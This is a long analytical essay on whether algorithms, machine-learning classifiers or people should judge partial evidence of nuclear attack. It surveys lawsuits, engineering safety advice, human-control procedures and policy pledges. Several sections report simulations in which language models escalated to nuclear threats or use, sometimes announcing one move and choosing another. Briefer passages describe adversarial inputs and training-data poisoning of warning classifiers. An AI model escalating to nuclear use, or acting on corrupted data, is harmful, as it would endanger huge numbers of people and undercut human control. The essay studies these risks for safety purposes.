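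More scenarios would narrow the gaps. But 32 combinations of signs, four possible attackers and four sizes of attack make 512 cases. Going through them at ten minutes each would take about 85 hours, and the list would still contain only attacks the advisers had imagined.

A better design would ask a person to decide when the match is poor. Lowther and McGiffin require human involvement if their algorithms disagree about the data, but every algorithm could agree that 40 missiles were coming when the president had never considered an attack of that size. The designers would need a separate rule for how close a match must be, and somebody would have to choose that threshold too.

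### The lawsuit against launch on warning

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to have the courts decide whether a government may lawfully fix such a decision in advance. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility supported him. His complaint defined launch on warning as any set of procedures that could launch nuclear missiles in response to an electronic warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun.

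*Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), the transcript of the appeal hearing in the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, sets out two constitutional claims. The first was that such a launch would start a war in peacetime, although only Congress can declare war. The second was that the president would be handing a computer a decision that the Constitution gives to the president. Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, accepted that Congress could fix the first problem by approving the policy, but not the second.

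One judge restated the theory so that it applies to any retaliation program. He suggested that if a computer will decide whether to strike, then officials who decide to install it are deciding to fight a nuclear war if certain things happen. On this view, they make the constitutionally important decision when they approve the rule, years before any launch.

The government's lawyer, John Penrose, said the issue was whether courts should consider the policy at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision". He argued that military and diplomatic affairs belonged to the president and Congress, and that Congress had approved any such capability by paying for it. A judge objected that funding something does not amount to approving it. One of the judges also challenged Johnson's side, asking whether a president facing foreign bombers over American soil would have to wait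 for Congress before sending up fighters. That judge thought the ability to respond quickly might deter an attack.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the district court dismissed Johnson's case in 1984 because it raised political issues that courts were not competent to decide. In November 1985 the appeals court upheld the dismissal because it found no evidence of an officially adopted policy, and federal courts cannot give advisory opinions.

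He then brought a second case, *Johnson v. Secretary of Defense*, which was pending when Borning wrote. This time he alleged that the secretary was already operating a launch-on-warning capability. He also changed his claim about delegation, now arguing that the president's powers had passed to subordinates because the president would have no time to decide. In 1988 the appeals court again considered a California resident's challenge to launch on warning, in an opinion by Judge Beezer. The challenge did not end the policy, which presidential candidates were still criticising decades later.

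The 1985 ruling left the constitutional question open, and it also makes a secret rule very hard to challenge. A citizen would need evidence that the government had adopted the rule, and the government would have strong reasons to classify that evidence. A launch would make the rule's existence plain, but by then a lawsuit would be pointless.

### Leveson's engineering advice

Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, credits the safety record of nuclear command systems mainly to very conservative engineering. The designers of American bombs prevented accidental explosions with simple mechanical devices and avoided software. She wants future systems to follow the same approach:

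- Remove unnecessary complexity, even if the system can then do less.
- Settle the requirements before starting the design.
- Use as little software as possible, and prefer hardware where engineers can check it more thoroughly.
- Leave out artificial intelligence, because nobody can yet provide adequate grounds for trusting it.

The second item is aimed at a common way of writing commercial software, in which programmers work out what a program should do while they build it. Leveson calls the arguments for this practice "nonsensical" and rejects it for any system where lives are at stake. Following her advice for a retaliation program would mean fixing the choice between three and four signs even earlier, before anyone had designed the software.

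She also warns against checking each part separately. In her account of the Mars Polar Lander, the legs produced false landing signals as they unfolded, which was normal behavior for them. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software each met their requirements.

Analysts using her own method, STPA, look for such combinations by working backwards from the disaster. They first draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Then, for every command, they ask when it would be dangerous and how that situation could arise. In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used STPA to look for ways its missile defence system might launch an interceptor by mistake.

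Leveson illustrates the results with a fictional system. Its computer enables firing when an operator gives permission and the system has at least one "active" track of an incoming object. Operators can set tracks to stop being active after a period without radar data, after the predicted time of impact, or after a confirmed interception. The designers had not properly considered what would happen if an operator switched off all three options. Old tracks would then stay active forever, and one mistaken entry could enable firing when nothing was incoming, even though every component was working as intended.

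A program that counts signs could easily have the same flaw. If operators could switch off the time limit on each sign, the program could count a false satellite report from Monday together with a false radar report from Friday. Leveson's analysts also found that commands to fire and to stop could travel by different channels and arrive in the wrong order. In a retaliation system, a message cancelling a launch might arrive before the launch command, when there is nothing to cancel.

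Leveson invented the method, so she is not a neutral judge of it, but these are specific faults that a check of individual components could have missed. The method still depends on what the analysts can imagine. Asking how the warning system could report missiles when there were none might or might not have led somebody to think of the moon in 1960.

Leveson's advice also conflicts with the best mathematical method for combining signs, which gives each sign a weight. Few people could check all the estimates behind those weights, while a rule that only counts signs is easy to read, check and explain to a president. She would presumably choose the counting rule and accept that it wastes some evidence. But she admits that keeping software out of critical functions "will not be possible going forward", so designers of future systems will have to decide how much complexity they can still check.

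## Would machine learning judge partial evidence better?

Machine learning would probably make each sensor better at distinguishing a missile from something harmless. It is much less likely to improve the final judgement about whether an attack is under way, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train a program on. It would also replace a rule that people can read with one that even its designers could not fully check, which is why Leveson wants to keep it out.

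### What a learned classifier would change

Rules that count signs of attack belong to an older kind of automation, in which people write if-then instructions for a program to follow. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that nuclear operations have used such programs for decades.

A learned classifier gets its rule from examples. Engineers give it thousands of past sensor readings, each with a label such as "missile" or "not a missile". The program predicts each label and adjusts its internal weights slightly when the prediction is wrong. After many rounds, it can estimate how likely each label is for a new reading.

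Such a program could use the brightness of a flash, the speed of an object, the time between two reports, and how long the line to the leadership had been dead, without having to reduce each of the five signs to present or absent. It could also learn that some signs tend to fail together, if its training examples included such failures. It would report a probability of attack, such as 72%, and nobody would write a "three of five" rule.

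### What people would still fix in advance

The designers would still make the important choices years before the system was used. They would choose the training examples and decide what counts as an attack. If they labelled a single stray missile as an attack, the classifier would learn to treat it as one.

They would still have to choose the threshold for action. If the estimated probability of an attack were 72%, the system would launch with a threshold of 70% but hold fire with one of 90%.

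The prior probability is easier to overlook, because the training data can set it without anyone choosing it. If half the examples are attacks, the classifier will behave as if the chance of an attack were 50% before any sign appeared.

#### A very accurate classifier and a very rare event

Suppose engineers test a classifier on 10,000 simulated attacks and 10,000 harmless events, and it labels 99.9% of each group correctly. In this test, 99.9% of its attack reports are correct.

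Suppose they connect it to the invented warning system, which has 1,000 occasions a year and one real attack per million occasions. The table shows the expected results over a million occasions, or a thousand years.

| | Reports an attack | Reports no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 real attack | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 999,999 harmless occasions | About 1,000 | About 999,000 |

The classifier is as good as it was in the test, but harmless events now outnumber attacks by a million to one. Only about one in a thousand of its alarms would be real, and it would give a false alarm about once a year. In the invented crisis, where one occasion in a thousand is an attack, half its alarms would be real.

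Despite its accuracy, this classifier would make about as many false launches as the two-of-five rule, and about 100 times as many as the three-of-five rule. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that always reported peace would be right on 99.9999% of occasions.

The designers could correct the prior and raise the threshold. But for an alarm in calm times to be more likely true than false, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about one in a million. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need about three million harmless occasions with no false alarms, which would take 3,000 years at 1,000 a year. They could test faster with simulated events, but would then be relying on the simulator's accuracy.

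### Better at missiles than at attacks

The case for machine learning is good where real examples are plentiful. Many countries test missiles and launch rockets into space, and warning sensors constantly detect harmless objects. A classifier can therefore learn from real data to tell whether something is a missile.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several uses of this kind. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in the readings that suggest a broken sensor.

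Horowitz and colleagues think automation could also help operators identify threats sooner, giving leaders more time to decide. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear policy, told ChinaTalk that AI would be "hugely beneficial" to early warning, although he wants the decision to use nuclear weapons to stay with the president. These are mostly plans and expectations, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement would be.

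Past false alarms suggest that machine learning would help in some cases but not others. A classifier trained on sunlit clouds might have recognised the reflections behind the 1983 alarm, and a fault detector might have flagged the 1980 display when it jumped from 2 missiles to 200. But the Norwegian rocket of 1995 and the Soviet missiles of March 1980 were real, so a classifier that reported a launch would have been right. As Agahi points out, deciding whether a launch is a threat requires an understanding of the political and military situation, which the software may lack.

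### No attack to learn from

No country has fired a nuclear missile at another, so engineers would have to simulate the attacks in the training data. The simulations would contain the designers' assumptions about the enemy, much as a written specification does. If every simulated attack began with hundreds of missiles from silos, the classifier might fail to identify three missiles from a submarine as an attack.

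A classifier can also learn the wrong difference between its examples. The harmless examples would come from real sensors, with noise and gaps in the data, while the attacks would come from a simulator that might produce smooth, complete tracks. The classifier could learn that smooth tracks mean an attack, and it would pass any test built from the same data. It might then miss a real attack because the readings were messy. It might also give the 1979 training tape, which was itself a simulation, a higher attack score than a real attack.

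#### Unfamiliar readings

A classifier normally gives an answer for any reading, even one unlike anything in its training, and it can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Suppose a classifier looks only at the number of objects on a radar. If harmless events in its training data produced fewer than ten objects and attacks more than a hundred, it could learn that more objects make an attack more likely. If the moon then produced thousands of echoes, it would report an attack with near certainty. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune in which neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern machine learning, made high-confidence predictions about unrecognisable images.

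The designers could add a check that refers unfamiliar readings to a person. This would have helped with the moon, but like a rule that rejects unexpected sequences of signs, it might also stop the program from answering a real attack.

#### Deliberate deception

An enemy could create misleading readings on purpose. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, describe "adversarial examples", inputs crafted so that a trained program reliably gets them wrong. Researchers had studied the problem for several years without finding a robust solution. Horowitz and colleagues add that an intruder could tamper with the training data so that the classifier learned the wrong thing.

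A warning system would be harder to fool than a program that sorts photographs. An enemy would need to know how the classifier responds, and would have to change the heat of a rocket engine or the radar echo of a warhead, or break into the network. But Avin and Amadae expect machine learning to appear first in less protected systems around the nuclear forces, including the simulators that militaries use to test strategies. If a classifier learned about attacks from such a simulator, someone who broke into the simulator could change what it learned.

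Designers might not notice errors in what a program has learned because, as Avin and Amadae write, developers cannot examine learned behaviour as closely as written rules. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning too immature to work without human control in nuclear operations. Programs have improved greatly since then, but they still have no real attacks to learn from.

A cautious designer could use classifiers to judge each sensor's readings and keep a short written rule for combining the results. Machine learning would then be used where there are real examples, and people could inspect the rule. The designer would again have to choose whether the rule should require three signs or four.

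### Language models in simulated crises

Most recent experiments on AI and nuclear decisions have tested what large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would do in a crisis. They have not tested whether the models can recognise an attack.

The first well-known results date from 2024, when Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play eight countries over 14 simulated days. All five models they tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to the point of using nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which escalated most, had not gone through the usual training on human feedback. These models are now several generations old.

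In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of that experiment to see whether users could reduce the escalation. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version of the game ten times. Under the original settings, the average escalation score was 6.37. Removing almost all randomness from the model's answers lowered the score to 3.33. Keeping the original randomness but asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting lowered it to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear actions.

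Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results do show that simple instructions matter, since fewer than 50 added words can halve the escalation. But this suggests that a careless instruction might also increase it. The countries still escalated to some extent in every version, and the scores did not measure whether they achieved their aims.

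#### Twenty-one games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, one model led each of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

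Each model took a side 14 times, including twice in a game against itself. The table shows how often it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose full strategic war, but it twice chose a slightly lower level that a rule simulating accidents then raised to the maximum. Gemini deliberately chose full strategic war once.

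Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75%. Both may be right, because the 95% counts every game in which at least one side used the weapons, while the three models' individual rates in the table average 76%.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is worrying for retaliation, where a missile's flight time sets a deadline. However, the games with deadlines also had different crisis scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

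No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which Payne finds puzzling. The scoring may explain part of this. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that conceded would usually have lost territory. The results therefore show that these models will use nuclear weapons in a game that rewards escalation, but they are weaker evidence of what the models would advise elsewhere. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

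#### The same question, five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers.

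In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model chose actual use in less than 2% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, although Claude Sonnet 4 had used tactical nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games. These are different versions of the model, and they were tested differently. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single choice, with no opponent to beat or territory to lose.

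The answers were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). The difference may partly reflect real differences in policy, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

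A more consistent model would not necessarily be safer. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in these scenarios and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether experts would have been more restrained or more consistent.

#### Choosing a move is a different task

These experiments provide little evidence about whether a classifier would mistake sunlight for missiles. They dealt with choices such as whether to threaten an opponent, which depend on what a state wants and how it expects the opponent to react, so Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to mark against. Whether an attack is under way does have a correct answer, even if nobody knows it yet.

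The models also read written descriptions of a crisis and did not have to work out from sensor data whether the events were real. The accidents in Payne's game came closest to that problem. When the software made a move more aggressive than the player had chosen, only that player knew it was a mistake, and the opponent had to guess whether it was deliberate. But the move had really happened within the game, so nobody had to consider that the report of it might be false.

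The experiments are more relevant to a system that recommends a response after an alarm. If its answers varied like those in the benchmark, the same alarm could lead it to recommend a nuclear threat on one run and a conventional response on the next.

### What nuclear states are known to use

Public information about AI in nuclear warning is limited and mostly American. According to Agahi, existing American systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and people interpret the results. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. This is close to judging the five signs together, but the software's stated purpose is to help analysts.

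Senior officers speak in more general terms. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, described integrating AI as part of a wider military modernisation that includes nuclear command, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. In August 2026 he also warned that adversaries could use AI to speed up cyberattacks or targeting, leaving less time for decisions, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. He did not explain in either statement what AI does inside the American warning system.

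Outside analysts disagree about how fast this is moving. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They mentioned some progress in using AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* warns of a more immediate danger. It infers from contracts and commanders' statements that the military is bringing AI into systems that predict launches, which could encourage a pre-emptive strike. One company it discusses, Rhombus Power, reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. About 25,000 of the 32,000 predictions its software made in 2023 were correct, or 78%. That figure is difficult to interpret without information on how hard the predictions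 were or how many concerned rare events. But if software like this supplied the intelligence sign, a mistaken prediction could be counted as a sign of attack before any missile had been launched.

None of these accounts describes a classifier that can order a launch, and seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Much less is public about warning systems outside the United States. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that the way the American and Chinese militaries are integrating AI is "obviously a well-kept secret".

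## Can people decide instead, or the decision be put off?

People can judge partial evidence better than a counting rule can if they have time to ask questions and can get answers from sources other than the software. Under American procedure, they have only minutes. For a country whose weapons can survive an attack, delaying the launch is probably a better safeguard than asking a person to approve it quickly, although a delayed order can also go wrong.

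### From the duty officer to the president

Under American policy, only the president can order a nuclear launch or cancel the order. Borning described the conferences that lead up to that decision, and Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes a similar sequence today:

1. Warning officers check a report against their other sensors and grade their confidence that the threat is real.
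2. They discuss it in a Missile Display Conference, which is fairly routine.
3. If it still looks serious, the senior duty officers at NORAD, the headquarters of the nuclear forces and the Pentagon hold a Threat Assessment Conference.
4. A Missile Attack Conference brings in the president and the other leaders.
5. A president who decides to strike proves his identity with codes from a card and chooses from a set of prepared options, which a military aide carries in a briefcase.
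6. The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a short encrypted message and sends it to the forces by several routes at once.

Most alarms stop at an early step; in 1979, only two reached the third and none the fourth. A program with a single threshold would have had only one chance to reject each of those alarms.

The officers also have to decide how much to trust each source. Hays notes that the main infrared satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, and that a report from them alone might be enough to wake the president. The United States is adding larger numbers of cheaper satellites, some of which have no such certification. Hays does not think anyone has settled how officers should weigh data from these newer satellites.

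No public rule determines how the president must respond to the warning. According to Hays, American plans contain elements of launching on warning, launching after the first explosions and riding out the attack, and the government deliberately leaves enemies unsure which it would choose. In a directive published by the National Security Archive, President Reagan treated launch on warning as a way to keep Moscow "uncertain". The president has not chosen a threshold for retaliation, so an enemy can't discover one and stay below it. A program's threshold would have to be kept secret to have the same effect.

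Some people inside this system doubted it, including William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant. In autumn 1979 he wrote a memorandum against the new option of launching under attack. He did not think the warning systems were good enough to justify firing Minuteman missiles quickly on electronic evidence.

### Asking why the fourth sign is missing

Suppose that in calm times three of the five signs are present: intelligence of war preparations, a satellite report of launches, and a dead line to the leadership. If there were an attack, the radars should have detected missiles by now, but they have not, and it is too early for explosions. In the invented example, the probability of an attack is about 7% if the radars are working and 42% if an unrelated fault has silenced them. An officer can telephone the radar station to find out whether the radars are working.

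A well-designed program could make the same distinction from a status signal. The officer can also ask questions that nobody wrote into the program, such as whether the radar crew changed anything that morning or whether builders have cut a cable near the capital. People can question the signs that are present, too. If the intelligence report rests on the same satellite as the launch report, three signs count as only two. Petrov doubted that the enemy would attack with only five missiles, judging from its likely plans and not from any sensor.

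How much a human check helps depends on how often people judge alarms correctly. The table adds this check to the invented example, assuming calm times and independent signs. In the second row, people reject 90% of false alarms but also 10% of real ones. In the third, they cannot tell false alarms from real ones and reject 5% of both.

| Who decides | Average time between false launches | Attacks answered at once |
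|---|---|---|
| Three-of-five program alone | 100 years | 99% |
| Three-of-five program, with people who judge well | 1,000 years | 89% |
| Three-of-five program, with people who nearly always agree | 107 years | 94% |
| Four-of-five program alone | 20,000 years | 92% |

On these figures, requiring a fourth sign works better than adding even the good judges to a three-of-five program. The comparison changes if a common cause can set off all the signs together. If one such fault occurred in every million occasions, the four-of-five program would launch by mistake about once in 950 years. People who recognised nine out of ten of those faults would reduce this to about once in 9,500 years, while a higher threshold would not help because every sign would already be present. People are therefore most useful against faults that counting signs cannot detect, as long as they don't rely on the equipment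 that has failed.

The third row is the most worrying because the people in it add almost nothing to safety, but an observer who saw them approving each launch might still describe the system as under human control.

### Deference to the machine

Psychologists call excessive trust in a computer's output automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on it in 1999, using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, while others had only the instruments. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events the aid didn't flag, and sometimes followed its recommendation even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

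Laboratory volunteers had less at stake and much less training than warning officers. A later experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn came closer to a military setting. In it, about 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with advice from a person or an algorithm. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A president who has had one short briefing on the warning software might well belong to the middle group.

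Neither experiment involved a nuclear alarm, so neither shows how often officers would defer to one. But there is good reason to expect the same problem with nuclear alarms. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a warning system nearly always reports no attack, and is nearly always right. At 1,000 reports a year, a crew could see 10,000 correct reports in ten years. That record would be very little help in deciding whether to believe the first report of an attack.

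Falcone and colleagues also expect operators to defer more to the software as they move further from the original data. They imagine a sergeant in 2028 who has always checked alarms against the raw readings. New machine-learning tools have made those readings inaccessible, and he has less than two minutes to report. Designers could instead give him a display that shows the raw readings and names the missing signs as clearly as the present ones, so that he has something to check the alarm against.

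People do not always defer to computers. The officers of June 1980 correctly doubted the displays, though some continued to act on them. Frequent false alarms may teach a crew to be sceptical. A program that rarely raised a false alarm would be safer in most respects, but its crew would have less reason to question a false alarm when one came.

Conventional war may already provide an example of people checking too little. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people during the 2026 war against Iran. The American military used AI to help identify targets in that war. One case cannot show whether the planners would have found the mistake without the software, but it does show that people in the process can miss one.

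#### A short menu and a few minutes

Falcone and colleagues write that planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch, which left 25 minutes for everything from detecting the missiles to reaching a decision. Much of that time has passed by the time the president has joined the conference and heard the warning.

Nobody could plan a nuclear strike in the remaining time, so the military prepares options in advance. Hays adds that the conferences follow a script. Both measures save time but narrow the president's choice. Suppose a screen shows an 88% probability of attack and the one response that best matches the president's earlier decisions, as Lowther and McGiffin propose for their manual mode. The president could confirm or refuse the response but could not check the 88% or work out an alternative, so the software would already have made most of the decision.

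Refusing would also be hard to defend afterwards. Falcone and colleagues argue that just having the option to launch early puts pressure on the president, who would be blamed for indecision if the attack proved real. Winnefeld describes a related problem. In exercises he observed, people thought they had to either launch immediately or do nothing, and he wants to give them another option.

### Order now, launch later

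Winnefeld calls his proposal "decide under attack". A president unsure about a warning could order a response to begin a few hours later. It would use submarine missiles, bombers that had taken off straight away, and any land-based missiles that survived. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order before anything was fired. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would carry out the order. A president who survived could change the plan to suit what had happened.

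An order to retaliate after a delay of a few hours suits a warning with three signs out of five, because by then the explosions would either have happened or not. The president would no longer have to guess, or fear that dying in the meantime would leave the attack unanswered.

The most serious objection is that a lost connection would lead to a launch. Soviet planners rejected a version of Perimeter with the same weakness. Winnefeld's version differs because a president has to give the order first, and Winnefeld stresses that it is not automatic in the way Russia's system reportedly is. But once the president has given the order, one more failure is enough to cause a mistaken launch. Winnefeld considers the odds minuscule, because the warning would have to be false and the president would then have to lose the whole command system, or die with no successor at hand, within the same few hours.

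That is right if the failures are independent. Suppose a false alarm led a president to give a delayed order once in 50 years, and the chance of then losing contact was 1 in 10,000. A mistaken launch would happen about once in 500,000 years. If one such alarm in a hundred came from an event that also cut off the president, it would happen about once in 5,000 years. Falcone and colleagues recognise that an enemy might fake a warning on several systems and then disrupt communications. They reply that the delay gives people time to find another channel, and that more channels would be working because no warheads had landed. Their reply is weaker if a terrorist bomb has destroyed the capital.

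Winnefeld's version of the proposal would keep the option of an immediate launch for a president who was certain, while Falcone and colleagues want the delayed response to replace launching under attack as the American posture. They cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggesting that hundreds of Minuteman missiles in their silos would survive a first strike. Russia's silos would by then be partly empty, so the United States would have fewer targets to hit. If the simulations are correct, waiting would weaken American retaliation much less than planners feared in the 1970s.

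Winnefeld answers two smaller objections. Some say bombers already provide this option, because their crews can turn back. He replies that bombers carry only a small part of the force, are rarely on alert and might not survive. Others say his plan would make land-based missiles unnecessary. He wants to keep them as insurance against technical faults in the other weapons and as the fastest way to respond.

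### Weapons that can wait

Submarines make delay possible without any standing order to launch, since the president can wait for explosions, find out who fired, and decide afterwards.

People who feared losing missiles in silos often left submarines out. In an interview held by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, a speaker recalls the charts that the strategist Paul Nitze used in the late 1970s. An attacker needed only two warheads to destroy a Minuteman missile carrying three, so each strike would destroy more warheads than it used. The planned MX missile, with ten warheads, would have been an even better target. The speaker objects that the charts left out perhaps 600 American missiles on submarines. He also blames the attacker's advantage on the American habit of putting many warheads on each missile. With only one warhead per missile, the attacker would have used two warheads to destroy one.

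Gottemoeller worries about advances in detecting submarines, but communication is a more immediate difficulty. A submarine that survives still needs an order, and Hays notes that there is no public evidence that American submarines carry anything like the British letters of last resort. The United States has aircraft with long trailing antennas that can send an order to submarines after an attack on the ground stations, but somebody with the authority to give one also has to survive. Protecting successors and their communications would therefore do more to get an order to the submarines than building another launch program.

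### Taking missiles off alert

A state can also de-alert its missiles, which means making them physically unable to launch quickly, for example by storing the warheads elsewhere. If crews needed a day to make a missile ready, a false alarm lasting half an hour could not lead to its launch, whether a president or a program had ordered the launch.

Bruce Blair campaigned against what he called the hair-trigger posture of American and Russian land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive, Minuteman missiles are ready to launch within seconds of a warning. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India has sponsored a UN resolution against such postures since 1998.

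De-alerting would also guard against faults unrelated to warning. On 10 January 1984, according to War on the Rocks, a fault in a Minuteman's guidance computer caused the crew to receive a signal that the missile was starting to launch itself. Security forces hurried to park a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied any real risk, but the procedure existed because somebody had thought an accidental launch possible. If the warheads had been removed from the missile, an accidental launch could not have led to a nuclear strike.

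The usual objection to de-alerting is that in a crisis both sides might rush to put their missiles back on alert, and whichever finished first could be tempted to attack before the other was ready. Each side might also suspect the other of secretly keeping some missiles on alert. Winnefeld would object for another reason, because he values land-based missiles for their ability to respond immediately, which de-alerting would remove.

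Both concerns matter less if submarines stay on patrol. An enemy that won the race would still face retaliation from the sea, so it would gain little by striking first. The two sides could also agree to return to alert in slow, visible steps, with inspections. The concerns are much harder to answer for a country that keeps nearly all its weapons in silos, which also has the strongest reason to want automatic retaliation.

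### Garwin's unarmed missiles

Garwin's plan to launch about 50 Minuteman missiles on a satellite warning included a way to delay the final decision. The missiles could take off unarmed, and their warheads would explode only if an encrypted command to arm them arrived during the flight. According to Borning, he also considered launching armed missiles that could be disarmed by command, or armed missiles that could not be disarmed. He wanted to limit the number launched so that a mistake would not use up the whole land-based force.

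The plan would launch the missiles from their silos before the enemy's warheads landed, but it would delay the decision by half an hour at most, because by then the missiles would have reached their targets.

Borning's main objection is that the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming, could not tell that they were unarmed, and might launch its own. In the five-sign illustration, Soviet satellites would detect the launches, radars would track the missiles, and intelligence might already have noticed the American alert. Those three signs would be enough for a Soviet three-of-five program to retaliate, even though the missiles had been launched unarmed to leave time to reconsider.

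In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987), Garwin said that if the Soviet Union had struck first, it would certainly have put its remaining weapons on launch under attack. An American response would then trigger their launch, whether or not the warheads were armed.

The best reply is that 50 missiles would be far too few to disarm the Soviet Union, so its leaders could wait before responding. If they waited for explosions, as Podvig thinks they normally would, the unarmed warheads would hit the ground without a nuclear explosion and the mistake would become clear. But the American safeguard would then depend on Soviet leaders holding their fire for half an hour while missiles flew toward them. Delaying the launch would be safer than launching and delaying the arming.

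All of these designs need a later message, and the designers have to choose what should happen if it does not get through.

| Design | How long the decision can wait | If no further message arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding under attack | A few hours | The forces launch |
| Submarines without standing orders | As long as they can stay at sea | Nothing happens |
| Missiles off alert | Until leaders order them ready | Nothing happens |
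| Garwin's plan, with a command to arm | About half an hour | The warheads do not explode |
| Garwin's alternative, with a command to disarm | About half an hour | The warheads explode |

Winnefeld's proposal and Garwin's disarm command would both let retaliation continue after the leaders had died, but a broken communications link could then turn a false alarm into a war. The other designs avoid that risk but could leave an attack unanswered. Adding time lets people collect the missing signs, but they must still decide beforehand what should happen if no message arrives.

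### Promises of human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, and some have supported UN texts on the subject. As of late 2026, no treaty required people to be in charge of these decisions.

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an official policy statement, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Chris McGuire, the former official who wants AI in early warning, told ChinaTalk that when he worked at the White House in 2021, he suggested ruling out AI for such decisions. He said defence officials found the idea strange because they couldn't see why anyone would use AI that way. Britain and France adopted similar wording later in 2022, and the head of US Strategic Command repeated the American version to the Senate in March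 2025.

Congress added a policy statement in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. As Hays quotes it, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The word "should" expresses what Congress wants, and the quoted passage contains no outright ban.

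On 16 November 2024, the United States and China each affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials had worked for about two years to get China to say so. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting, and Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control director, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement. The sentence is narrower than American policy, which also covers the actions that inform a decision.

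#### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, its first on AI in nuclear command. The non-binding resolution demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that AI systems will not on their own start a decision to use nuclear weapons.

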